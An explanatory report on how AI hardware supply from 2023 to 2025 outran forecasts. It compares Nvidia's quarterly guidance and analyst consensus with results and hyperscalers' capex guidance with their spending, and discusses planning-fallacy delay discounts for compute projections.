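# AI hardware supply that exceeded forecasts, 2023 to 2025, and what it means for compute projections

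## What was forecast and what counts as a surprise

Nvidia (2023), the largest seller of AI chips, forecast on May 24 that it would have $11.00 billion of revenue in the quarter ending that July. It later reported $13.51 billion.

From 2023 to 2025, Nvidia's sales and the investment budgets of the largest cloud companies grew faster than most forecasters expected. So did the AI business of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. Projections of how much computing power, or "compute", AI developers will have in a few years often include a discount for delays, because chips, factories and data centers tend to arrive later than planned. Whether the above-forecast results justify shrinking or dropping that discount depends on what the forecasts were about, and at which point in the supply chain.

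### From budget to operating compute

Demand for AI hardware starts with the buyers' budgets. The most important buyers are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Their capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. They use part of it to order AI accelerators, processors specialized for the arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia designs more of these than anyone else, but Google, Amazon and AMD have their own designs, and all four depend on TSMC for manufacturing.

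TSMC fabricates the processors on 12-inch silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into dozens of pieces called dies. It then uses a process called CoWoS to join the dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that come mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, assumes that a wafer is complete about 10 weeks before the finished accelerator goes on sale, and that packaging with memory begins about 8 weeks before. Both figures are rough (the plausible range for the wafer is 8 to 14 weeks), and neither includes the time TSMC needs to fabricate the wafer. Most buyers then need the accelerator inside a server. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of them. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that Nvidia's own H100 servers brought in about a fifth of its data-center revenue.

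The lags described so far last weeks, but building a data center takes much longer. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large sites Epoch AI tracks by satellite take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. After the roof is on, Epoch AI allows 150 days by default for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network, and longer if cooling or power equipment is missing. Power can take longer still. According to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center*, the wait for a grid connection rose from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more, and large transformers take two to four years to arrive. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that chips sit in warehouses when there isn't enough electricity to run them. Chips count as operating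 compute only once they are installed, powered and in use.

Four public numbers recur in forecasts of AI hardware, and each belongs to a different point on this chain.

| Public number | Where it sits | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | The budget, when a company announces a plan; the purchase, when it reports results | Mixes servers with buildings and power equipment |
| TSMC revenue | The shipment of finished wafers, some 10 weeks before the accelerator's sale | Includes chips for phones and other products |
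| Nvidia revenue | The sale of the accelerator or server | Includes networking gear, gaming chips and some software |
| H100e sold | Delivery to the customer | An estimate, and silent on whether the chip is running |

An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

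Chip counts have to be estimated because companies rarely disclose them. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the "compute" part of data-center revenue (80–85% of the total in recent years, the rest being networking), splits it among chip models using the company's commentary, and divides by estimated prices. The one good check on the result comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed sales of 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.54 million. They are close enough to trust for the broad trend, but not accurate enough for a 10% surprise in H100e to mean much.

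There is no comparable public total for operating compute. The 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* accounted for about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered worldwide by late 2025. The remaining chips may well have been running elsewhere, but nobody outside the companies could count them in the same way.

Dollar figures also vary widely depending on where in the supply chain they are measured. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that producing the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost about $53 billion in total in 2025. Nvidia (2026) alone reported revenue of $215.9 billion for nearly the same twelve months. Profit margins, networking and server parts account for much of the difference, so an error in forecasting one figure does not imply an error of the same size in the other.

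Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday of January and takes its number from the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2024 closed on January 28, 2024 (Nvidia, 2024), so it covers nearly the same twelve months as calendar 2023. The quarter from May to July 2023, when revenue was $13.51 billion, is the second quarter of fiscal 2024.

### Scoring a forecast

Guidance is a company's own public forecast of its revenue or spending. Consensus is the average or median of financial analysts' published estimates. Independent forecasts come from people outside both groups, such as researchers who project AI compute several years ahead. Managers have a reason to set guidance low, because falling short of it disappoints shareholders. Analysts who have watched a company beat its guidance can set their own estimates above it.

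The forecast ratio is the outcome divided by the forecast, so a value above 1 means the forecast was too low. The ratio for Nvidia's May 2023 guidance is 1.23. The ratio depends on whose forecast is used. For the quarter that ended on July 28, 2024, Statista lists company guidance of $28 billion, an analyst consensus of $28.8 billion and an outcome of $30 billion. The ratio is 1.07 using the guidance and 1.04 using the consensus.

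Whether a miss counts as a surprise also depends on the forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Nvidia gave its May 2023 guidance 67 days before the quarter closed, when more than three weeks of the quarter had already passed. Missing by 23% is remarkable over so short a horizon, but it would be a very good result for a projection made three years ahead.

An upside surprise is an outcome above what a named forecast, made on a known date, had predicted. The date matters because people looking back overestimate how predictable an outcome was, so a vague memory that "everyone expected less" is weak evidence. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) used a stricter definition, counting as surprises only outcomes that fell outside a range the forecaster had given in advance. They cited a review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips of many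 studies in which people set such ranges. The ranges should have missed the true value 2% of the time, but typically missed it more than 25% of the time. Nvidia's guidance had a range of plus or minus 2%, and the outcome was $2.29 billion above the top of it. But Nvidia attached no probability to that range, so it is hard to say how overconfident the company was.

### The planning fallacy and the delay discount

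In the same work, Kahneman and Tversky gave a reason to expect lateness. They described a planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate a project's duration or cost even when similar projects ran over. Their examples were scientists and writers, who repeatedly miss deadlines without adjusting the next one, and engineers estimating how long power station repairs would take. Wishful thinking explains part of this bias, but it often persists even when planners are penalized for underestimating.

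Kahneman and Tversky attributed the planning fallacy to what they called an internal approach to prediction, in which the planner thinks through the parts of the project at hand. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent ones at 5% apiece, the chance of at least one is about 40%. An AI data center can be delayed by problems with accelerators, memory, transformers, cooling or the grid connection. General experience doesn't seem to help planners much. Buehler et al. (1994) found that people can be rather pessimistic about their own predictions in general and still be optimistic about the particular task ahead.

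The remedy is an external approach. The forecaster picks a reference class, meaning a set of similar past projects, and asks how those turned out. Kahneman and Tversky then combine the two kinds of evidence:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, from 0 for useless predictions to 1 for perfect ones. For example, suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and ρ is about 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

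Choosing the class is difficult because a broad one, such as all large construction projects, offers many cases that may not resemble the one in question, while a narrow one, such as gigawatt-scale AI campuses, offers close matches but very few of them. Kahneman and Tversky also conceded that corrected forecasts stay near the class average and will almost never predict an unprecedented outcome, a limitation that bears directly on AI hardware. They answered that a forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones. Accepting this limitation seems right as a general policy, but it means that a sensible forecaster in early 2023 could follow the procedure faithfully and still miss a boom.

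A delay discount applies this thinking to a compute projection. The forecaster lowers the projection because chips, factories and data centers tend to arrive late. Measuring how late past projects were is a better way to set the discount than adding a few months by feel. Kahneman and Tversky thought such a "slippage factor" was rarely adequate, because the new date stays anchored to the old one.

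The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, applies an explicit delay discount to its forecasts of electricity demand. In *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (2025), ERCOT looked at large new customers due to connect between 2022 and 2024. They came online about 220 days late on average, and the data centers among them drew only 49.8% of the power they had requested. Of the demand backed only by a letter from a utility officer, 55.4% had materialized. ERCOT therefore pushed every new large project back by 180 days and multiplied the requests by those percentages. Both percentages apply to a data center with only a letter behind it, so a 100-megawatt request counts as about 28 megawatts. According to Utility Dive, the adjustments lowered the forecast for total Texas demand in 2030 from the 208 gigawatts that utilities had reported to 138.

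The same history can support quite different discounts. ERCOT assumed a 365-day delay and counted the energy behind officer letters at 20% when planning its own revenue, where an optimistic error would leave it short of money. By June 2025, it had removed the 180-day delay from its transmission planning and was counting contracted projects in full, though it kept the percentage cuts for other projects (*2025 RTP Load Update*, 2025). In May 2026, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered regulators a new discount based on how many large computing projects had connected on schedule, but recommended an alternative forecast whose criteria the industry had examined more closely and which ERCOT considered a firmer starting point.

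If compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a delay of *d* years leaves a fraction *g*<sup>−*d*</sup> of the projected amount at any given date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, if every installation slipped by 180 days, the compute coming online in a given quarter would be 64% of the plan, and a one-year slip would leave 40%.

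This calculation holds only if the baseline projection being discounted assumes that everything arrives on time. A list of announced projects usually does, but a trend based on compute that was already operating reflects past delays, so a forecaster who applies the usual discount to it subtracts those delays twice.

### Late projects and plans that were too small

Suppose a cloud company plans to open a data center with 100,000 chips in January but opens it in July, at the planned size. Now suppose demand jumps, and by July the company has also filled a second building that no one had planned. The first building is still six months late, but a forecaster who relied on the original plan would have underestimated the company's compute from July onward.

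The Texas figures show how quickly a list of plans can grow. When ERCOT asked utilities in 2024 how much data centers would add by 2030, they expected 29.6 gigawatts. A year later, they expected 78.0 gigawatts. Even a forecaster who had discounted the 2024 list accurately for delays would have started from less than half of the later total. These figures don't show how much of the increase will ever draw power.

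When plans were too small, the effect appears early in the supply chain, in capex and chip sales. Delays in opening data centers appear later, in operating compute. They may hardly affect Nvidia's revenue, because the company can book a sale before the customer has a powered rack for the chip, so Nvidia can have a record quarter during widespread construction delays. Spending above forecast can also result from the planning fallacy, which covers cost as well as time, since a company that pays more than it planned for the same building raises its capex without adding chips.

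The question for 2023 to 2025 is whether plans that were too small offset projects that ran late, in which case a projection with no discount for delays would have been about right. Answering it requires measuring both errors in the same unit, for the same date and against the same baseline.

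## Nvidia's data-center revenue against forecasts

Nvidia's data-center division sells AI accelerators and the networking equipment that links them. Its revenue rose from $4.28 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2023, about 60% of the company's total, to $62.3 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2026, or 91%. Nvidia gives revenue guidance only for the whole company, as do most of the analysts' estimates reported in the press. In 2023, unexpected gaming-chip sales could still make such a forecast wrong, but by 2025 it was almost entirely a forecast of data-center sales.

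### The May 2023 forecast

Nvidia began 2023 in a slump. Demand for chips had surged early in the pandemic and then stopped suddenly, leaving suppliers with large stocks, as Patrizio (2023), in *Nvidia Q1 FY24 results*, recounts. For the quarter ending April 30, Nvidia had forecast revenue of $6.5 billion. Analysts expected $6.51 billion, more than a fifth below the year before, according to Zacks' *Is a Beat Likely for NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) in Q1 Earnings?*

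On May 24, Nvidia reported revenue of $7.19 billion, 11% above its guidance. In the same release, it forecast $11.00 billion for the quarter ending in July. That was 54% above the analysts' estimate of $7.15 billion, which Rexaline (2023) reported in *Nvidia Stock Goes Parabolic After Chipmaker Reports Q1 Beat*. Huang said that the company was "significantly increasing" its supply of data-center products to meet demand.

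Analysts revised their forecasts within days. The research firm Morningstar raised its forecast of data-center growth over the next five years from 19% to 30% a year. By August, the average revenue estimate for the July quarter was $11.2 billion, according to Axios' *Nvidia stock soars to record high, reports $13.5B in revenue for Q2* (2023). That was barely above Nvidia's own forecast, and Nvidia then reported $13.51 billion.

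The forecast ratio for that quarter is 1.23 against Nvidia's guidance, 1.20 against the August consensus, and 1.89 against analysts' expectations just before the May announcement. The two lower ratios leave out most of the surprise because analysts had already copied Nvidia's guidance into their estimates by August.

Nearly all of the growth came from AI hardware. Data-center revenue rose by $6.0 billion in three months, to $10.32 billion, while Nvidia's other revenue rose by less than $0.3 billion. Nvidia then forecast total revenue of $16.0 billion for the quarter ending in October; analysts had expected $12.6 billion. Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted by Fortune (2023), took the forecast as a sign that Nvidia might get more chips from its manufacturers than expected. If so, analysts had underestimated supply as well as demand.

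### Twelve quarters of results

The table below covers fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026, roughly calendar 2023 to 2025. Guidance and results are from Nvidia's quarterly releases. All the consensus figures are from Stocknear's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*, and a dash marks a quarter with no Stocknear figure. Stocknear doesn't name the source of its estimates, but they match those of LSEG (formerly Refinitiv), which compiles analysts' estimates, for the quarters that ended in July 2023, January 2024 and July 2024.

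| Fiscal quarter (month it ended) | Guidance, $bn | Consensus, $bn | Total revenue, $bn | Data-center revenue, $bn | Ratio to guidance | Ratio to consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q1 (Apr 2023) | 6.5 | – | 7.19 | 4.28 | 1.11 | – |
| 2024 Q2 (Jul 2023) | 11.0 | 11.22 | 13.51 | 10.32 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| 2024 Q3 (Oct 2023) | 16.0 | 16.12 | 18.12 | 14.51 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| 2024 Q4 (Jan 2024) | 20.0 | 20.62 | 22.10 | 18.40 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
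| 2025 Q1 (Apr 2024) | 24.0 | 24.65 | 26.04 | 22.6 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 2025 Q2 (Jul 2024) | 28.0 | 28.70 | 30.04 | 26.3 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| 2025 Q3 (Oct 2024) | 32.5 | 33.13 | 35.08 | 30.8 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 2025 Q4 (Jan 2025) | 37.5 | 38.04 | 39.33 | 35.6 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 2026 Q1 (Apr 2025) | 43.0 | 43.25 | 44.06 | 39.1 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 2026 Q2 (Jul 2025) | 45.0 | – | 46.74 | 41.1 | 1.04 | – |
| 2026 Q3 (Oct 2025) | 54.0 | – | 57.01 | 51.2 | 1.06 | – |
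| 2026 Q4 (Jan 2026) | 65.0 | – | 68.13 | 62.3 | 1.05 | – |

Nvidia beat its guidance in all twelve quarters, but by a shrinking percentage. Much of the decline is due to the company's growth. In each of the six quarters from July 2023 to October 2024, revenue exceeded guidance by $2.0 billion to $2.6 billion. Quarterly revenue grew 2.6-fold over the same period, so a similar dollar amount became a much smaller percentage. Nvidia seems to have left itself a fairly constant cushion, though six similar amounts aren't enough to establish that this was deliberate.

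Revenue was lowest relative to guidance in the quarter ending in April 2025, when new US export rules kept Nvidia from shipping another $2.5 billion of chips to China, according to the company. With those sales, the ratio of revenue to guidance would have been 1.08.

The data-center division's revenue also came closer to forecasts over time. In the April 2024 quarter, it was $22.6 billion against a consensus of $21.2 billion, a ratio of 1.07 (S&P Global, 2024). The next quarter it was $26.3 billion against $25.0 billion, which accounted for all of the $1.3 billion by which Nvidia's total revenue beat forecasts. In the April 2025 quarter, the division's revenue was $39.1 billion, the same as analysts expected.

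When Nvidia reports results, it also gives revenue guidance for the quarter already under way, and in 2023 the guidance was usually the bigger news. It exceeded the consensus by 54% in May, 27% in August and 12% in November, when Nvidia forecast $20 billion against the $17.9 billion consensus given in Bloomberg's *Nvidia fails to satisfy lofty investor expectations for AI boom* (2023). The gap was 8% in February 2024, based on figures in Leswing's *Nvidia posts record revenue up 265% on booming AI business*. It was 4% that May, based on King's *Nvidia shares jump 4% as the AI boom fuels another blockbuster quarter* (2024), and under 3% in August. In May 2025 guidance was below the consensus, at $45.0 billion against $45.9 billion, after Nvidia allowed for about $8 billion of lost sales to China.

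These estimates come from several compilers, but the differences between compilers are usually a percent or two, too small to produce the trend.

Dividing each result by the consensus from just before Nvidia gave its guidance captures both parts of the surprise. For the six quarters ending July 2023 to October 2024, the ratios were 1.89, 1.44, 1.23, 1.17, 1.12 and 1.11. Analysts improved quickly, but their average forecast for the October 2024 quarter was still about a tenth too low with only about two months of the quarter left. The usual comparison, which uses the consensus on the eve of the results, shows about half of that error.

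### What a small beat means

About two-thirds of S&P 500 companies beat their revenue estimates in a normal quarter, according to the financial data company FactSet, and the share has been closer to 70% in recent years. If each company had an independent 70% chance of a beat every quarter, about 6% of them, or almost 30 companies, would beat their estimates eight quarters in a row, as Nvidia did against the Stocknear consensus. The actual number is probably higher, because a company that beats once is likely to do so again. The streak is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia was unusual, and only the size of its beats can distinguish it from other companies.

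Research on guidance helps explain why companies so often beat analysts' forecasts. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, studied a pattern in which analysts start with profit estimates that are too high and lower them until the company can beat them. The pattern was strongest where the company or its insiders sold shares after the results, which suggests that managers contribute to it. Cotter, Tuna and Wysocki (2006), in *Expectations Management and Beatable Targets*, found that analysts react quickly to public guidance, and that their final estimates are more likely to be beatable when a company gives it.

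Analysts' revenue forecasts for Nvidia stayed close to the company's guidance. In the eight quarters with a Stocknear figure, the final consensus was 0.6% to 3.1% above guidance. The consensus just before results is therefore hardly an independent forecast, since it is Nvidia's guidance plus a small allowance because Nvidia usually beats it.

The walk-down itself fits poorly, however, because analysts raised their estimates for most of this period, although by May 2025 they had trimmed their data-center estimates for the April quarter and for fiscal 2026 as a whole. Cautious guidance could explain the last few percent of each beat, but not the jump in May 2023, when the guidance itself exceeded analysts' forecasts.

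A beat of 1% or 2% can also be a miss against another data provider's consensus. ChartMill's *NVIDIA CORP (NVD.DE) Earnings History & Surprises* uses a consensus of $44.17 billion for the April 2025 quarter and $46.98 billion for the July quarter, which makes both results slight misses. Stocknear's figure makes the April result a 2% beat. Before the July-quarter results, MoneyWeek reported an LSEG average of $46.02 billion, which makes the July result a 1.6% beat.

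Investors seem to have expected more than the average published forecast. In November 2023, Nvidia's shares fell as much as 6.3% in late trading after the company gave guidance 12% above the consensus, and Bloomberg noted that some projections were as high as $21 billion. The shares fell 8% in August 2024 after revenue came in 5% above forecasts, according to NBC Los Angeles (2024). In August 2025, Nvidia's guidance of $54.0 billion was roughly in line with the consensus but disappointed the market because some analysts had hoped for more than $56 billion, as S&P Global reported. Revenue for the quarter the guidance covered was $57.0 billion.

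For fiscal 2026, the quarterly results alone give little reason to think that well-informed people were underestimating Nvidia as each quarter closed. The 2023 beats are different, because neither cautious guidance nor the choice of provider could plausibly produce a gap of 20%, let alone 89%.

### Forecasts made a year or more ahead

Projections of AI compute usually look years ahead, so analysts' expectations from long before each period began are a more relevant test. Visible Alpha, a service owned by S&P Global, averages analysts' detailed models and tracks how the average changes. The table shows its consensus for data-center revenue at several dates. The figures come from Visible Alpha's *Nvidia (NVDA) Earnings Preview* (2024), its *Nvidia Earnings Preview* (2024) for the following November, S&P Global's *Nvidia Earnings Preview* (2025) and two S&P Global reviews of Nvidia's 2024 results.

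| Period forecast | Date of consensus | Months to end of period | Consensus, $bn | Outcome, $bn | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 Q1 | January 2023 | 15 | 5.1 | 22.6 | 4.43 |
| Fiscal 2025 Q3 | January 2024 | 9 | 20.8 | 30.8 | 1.48 |
| Fiscal 2026 Q1 | January 2024 | 15 | 21.6 | 39.1 | 1.81 |
| Fiscal 2025, full year | February 2024 | 11 | 93.5 | 115.2 | 1.23 |
| Fiscal 2026, full year | May 2024, before results | 20 | 130 | 193.7 | 1.49 |
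| Fiscal 2026, full year | August 2024 | 17 | 168 | 193.7 | 1.15 |
| Fiscal 2026, full year | November 2024 | 14 | 170.8 | 193.7 | 1.13 |
| Fiscal 2026, full year | Early 2025 | about 11 | 188.6 | 193.7 | 1.03 |
| Fiscal 2026, full year | May 2025 | 8 | 181.9 | 193.7 | 1.06 |

These errors are much larger than the quarterly beats. In January 2023, analysts expected $5.1 billion of data-center revenue for the April 2024 quarter, the first of fiscal 2025. Nvidia reported $22.6 billion, which was $17.5 billion more. Analysts had raised their estimate by $16.1 billion before the results came out, so the official beat was only $1.4 billion, or 8% of the original error. For the October 2024 quarter, the final beat was about 18% of the error in analysts' January estimate. For the April 2025 quarter, it was approximately zero, although the January 2024 estimate had also been $17.5 billion too low.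 In all three quarters, analysts corrected most of their early error before the results came out, and in two of them they corrected more than 90% of it.

January 2023 was close to the worst possible starting point for the analysts because Nvidia was still working through its surplus stock and OpenAI had released ChatGPT only about two months earlier. The ratio of 4.43 comes from forecasts made at the very start of a boom, so it is a poor estimate of the normal error at 15 months. For forecasts made a year later, when the boom was obvious, the ratio at the same horizon was 1.81, which is far better but would still be a very large miss in most industries.

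In January 2023, analysts expected data-center revenue of $5.1 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2025. If they also expected revenue to grow every quarter until then, their forecast for all of fiscal 2024 was at most four times that, or $20.4 billion. Actual revenue that year was $47.5 billion, at least 2.3 times the forecast. This is a rough inference from a single quarter's estimate, but even an error of several billion dollars in the inferred annual total would leave the ratio near 2.

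Morningstar's forecast is useful here because it came after the May 2023 shock, when the firm had just raised its growth rate by more than half. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $15.0 billion in fiscal 2023. Growth of 30% a year from there would bring it to about $56 billion in fiscal 2028:

15.0 × 1.30<sup>5</sup> ≈ 55.7

Nvidia's data-center revenue was $62.3 billion in the one quarter that ended in January 2026, two years before the date the firm's forecast was for. One firm's forecast is weak evidence about analysts in general, but it shows that a forecaster could raise its estimate sharply after the May 2023 news and still end up far too low.

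The forecasts for fiscal 2026 show how revisions tend to follow Nvidia's own announcements. On May 22, 2024, eight months before the fiscal year began, the consensus for that year's data-center revenue was $130 billion. By May 28, after Nvidia's results and Huang's upbeat comments about the Blackwell chips, it was $144 billion. By the end of August it was $168 billion, according to S&P Global (2025), even though Nvidia had just postponed Blackwell production. The ratio of actual to forecast revenue is 1.49 with the May 22 forecast and 1.15 with the August one, so the "one-year error" depends heavily on the month chosen.

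Just before Nvidia's May 2024 results, analysts' forecasts of its data-center revenue for fiscal 2026 ranged from $96.4 billion to $187.0 billion. A week later, the highest was $189.9 billion. Actual revenue was $193.7 billion, above every forecast. This was a surprise even in the stricter sense of falling outside a range stated in advance, although the range here consists of single estimates by different analysts, who may not have ruled out a higher number. By August, the highest estimate had risen to $212.5 billion, and the eventual outcome fell within the range.

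Analysts then came close for fiscal 2026. In early 2025, they expected $188.6 billion of data-center revenue, which was only 3% too low. By May they had cut the estimate to $181.9 billion, which made it less accurate. A forecaster looking only at this year could reasonably have concluded that forecasts had caught up and that revenue would stop exceeding them.

Nvidia's revenue again beat analysts' early forecasts by a wide margin in 2026. In February, the company forecast $78 billion for the quarter ending in April, while analysts expected an average of $72.6 billion (Bajwa, 2026). It reported $81.6 billion (Nvidia, 2026), 12% more than analysts had expected before the guidance. For the July quarter, it forecast $91 billion, against a consensus of $87.2 billion (Morningstar, *Nvidia dominance continues*), and reported $96.2 billion. That result was 10% above the consensus from May but only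 4.2% above the final one (S&P Global, 2026).

The error was again larger over the longer horizon. In June 2025, analysts expected $56.4 billion of data-center revenue for the July 2026 quarter (Otto, 2026, *Nvidia earnings preview*). By late August 2026, days before the results, they expected $85.7 billion, 52% more.

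## Cloud companies' repeated increases in investment plans

Nvidia's data-center revenue more than tripled between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024, from $15.0 billion to $47.5 billion. Over nearly the same period, its largest customers' combined capital expenditure fell slightly. Vanguard's chart *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $159 billion in 2022, $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025.

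Vanguard doesn't name the companies it counts, but its totals closely match those for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta in three of the four years. The company figures below come mostly from Platformonomics, a blog that has reviewed cloud capital spending (capex) every year for a decade. The reviews used here are *Follow the CAPEX* (2024), its 2025 edition and *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The figures include finance leases, which work much like buying equipment with borrowed money. The 2022 figures for Amazon and Microsoft are calculated from the changes that Platformonomics reports for 2023.

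| Capex by calendar year, $bn | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 67 | 53.7 | 83.9 | 134.7 |
| Microsoft | 28.4 | 41.2 | 75.6 | 118 |
| Alphabet | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.5 |
| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 |
| Four companies together | about 159 | 155 | 251 | 416 |
| Vanguard's total | 159 | 154 | 241 | 416 |

### The 2023 dip

Amazon was the main cause of the dip in the four companies' combined capex. Its capex fell by about $13 billion and Meta's by $4 billion, while Microsoft's rose by almost $13 billion and Alphabet's barely changed. Most of Amazon's cut had little to do with computing. The company had doubled its warehouse network during the pandemic and built a delivery network the size of UPS's, and by 2023 it had more capacity in both than it needed. Capex at AWS, its cloud business, fell by only about $3 billion. If Amazon's capex outside AWS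 had stayed level, the four companies' total would have risen by about $7 billion.

Meta did cut its 2023 capex guidance, four times in all. In October 2022, Meta (2022) forecast $34–39 billion for the following year and attributed nearly all of the growth to AI capacity. It soon lowered the top of the range to $37 billion. On February 1, Meta (2023) reduced the range to $30–33 billion after canceling several data center projects and switching to a cheaper design that could handle both AI and other work. It cut the range again to $27–30 billion in July and to $27–29 billion in October. Meta spent $28.1 billion, which gives a forecast ratio of 0.77 against the midpoint of the first range.

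Meta attributed the July cut to savings, particularly on non-AI servers, and to late projects and equipment deliveries that pushed some spending into 2024. Such delays can lower one year's capex and raise the next year's without changing what the company plans to build. They probably don't explain why Meta's 2024 spending exceeded its guidance, because Meta first gave that guidance three months after the July cut and presumably included the postponed purchases.

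AI chip purchases could surge while total capex fell because the chips were still a small part of these companies' capex budgets. Microsoft was the biggest spender on AI at the time, and Platformonomics estimated that AI added about $9 billion to its 2023 capex, or 22% of the total. The estimate was based on how far capex had risen above its usual share of revenue. The companies also saved money on ordinary servers. Alphabet, for example, had usually replaced its servers in a wave every four years, but by the end of 2023 it still hadn't started the replacement due in 2022.

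Some of the chips also went to other buyers. Microsoft was spending billions to rent capacity from smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda. Microsoft records the rent as an operating expense, so those chips never appear in its capex, although Nvidia still records the sale. Anyone who used the big companies' total capex to estimate AI chip purchases in 2023 would have got even the direction of change wrong.

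*Webscale Market Review, 4Q24*, which covers a larger group of internet and cloud companies, reports that their capex also fell in 2023, by 3%. In the four quarters of 2024, the group's capex grew by 26%, 53%, 61% and 78% from the same quarter a year earlier.

### Guidance against spending

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta give guidance for calendar years. The table compares their guidance with what they spent. The ratio uses the first dollar figure the company gave for each year, or the midpoint if it gave a range.

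| Year | Company | Guidance, $bn (date) | Spending, $bn | Ratio to first figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Alphabet | Flat, or about 31.5 (Feb 2023) | 32.3 | 1.03 |
| 2023 | Amazon | Slightly over 50 (Aug 2023) | 53.7 | – |
| 2023 | Meta | 34–39 (Oct 2022), 34–37 (soon after), 30–33 (Feb 2023), 27–30 (Jul), 27–29 (Oct) | 28.1 | 0.77 |
| 2024 | Alphabet | "Notably larger" than 2023 (early 2024) | 52.5 | – |
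| 2024 | Amazon | Higher than 2023 (Feb 2024), 75 (Oct) | 83.9 | 1.12 |
| 2024 | Meta | 30–35 (Oct 2023), 30–37 (Feb 2024), 35–40 (spring), 37–40 (Jul) | 39.2 | 1.21 |
| 2025 | Alphabet | 75 (Feb 2025) | 91.5 | 1.22 |
| 2025 | Amazon | 105 (Feb 2025) | 134.7 | 1.28 |
| 2025 | Meta | 60–65 (early 2025), 64–72 (spring), 66–72 (Jul) | 72.2 | 1.16 |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Platformonomics, 2023) reports Alphabet's guidance of flat capital spending for 2023. Meta gave its spending ranges for 2024 in its releases of October 2023, February 2024 and July 2024, and *A $400 billion bonanza* (Nguyen and Bary, 2025) reports its later ranges for 2025. Alphabet and Meta raised their forecasts again late in 2025, according to Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, an article from the investment firm Coatue.

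Amazon's ratios are less certain than the others because its definition of capex seems to be narrower than Platformonomics'. S&P Global (2023) gives Amazon's 2022 capex as $59 billion, about $8 billion less than the figure in the first table. If 2023 spending by Amazon's definition also fell by 20%, it came to roughly $47 billion, a little below the guidance. A gap of about $8 billion would account for nearly all of the $8.9 billion by which Amazon seems to have exceeded its October forecast for 2024, but much less of the $30 billion overshoot in 2025.

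For 2024, the guidance was too vague to help forecasters much. By early February, only Meta of the three had given a dollar figure. It had just raised the top of its range by $2 billion, citing its "evolving understanding" of how much AI capacity it would need. Amazon declined to give a number because it was still working through its plans. Alphabet said its capex would be notably larger than in 2023, and it was 63% larger.

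The 2025 figures are a better test because all three companies gave numbers early in the year, and they then spent 16% to 28% more. Capex guidance covers spending that the company controls, while Nvidia's revenue guidance depends on what customers buy. Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion and spent $91.5 billion, so either it decided to buy more or the same purchases cost more. Meta's 2025 spending was 11% above the top of its first range and slightly above the top of its July range.

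### Microsoft's fiscal years and leases

Microsoft's fiscal year ends on June 30, so its guidance can't go in the same table. In July 2023, the company expected capex to rise every quarter through fiscal 2024, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q4 Earnings*. City AM's *Microsoft charges ahead with spending to serve AI demand* (2023) reported that quarterly capex had just reached $10.7 billion, up from $7.8 billion three months earlier. A year later, quarterly capex was $19 billion, and the total for fiscal 2024 was $55.7 billion, according to RTÉ (2024). Spending in the last quarter of 2023 was lower than Microsoft had expected because a delivery of outside computing capacity slipped into the next quarter.

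On its July 2024 earnings call, Microsoft said only that fiscal 2025 capex would be higher than in fiscal 2024. By early 2025 its guidance for the year was about $80 billion, and analysts expected the figure to rise to $94 billion, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* (2025). Fiscal 2025 ran from July 2024 to June 2025, so neither calendar-year total above can be used to check the forecast.

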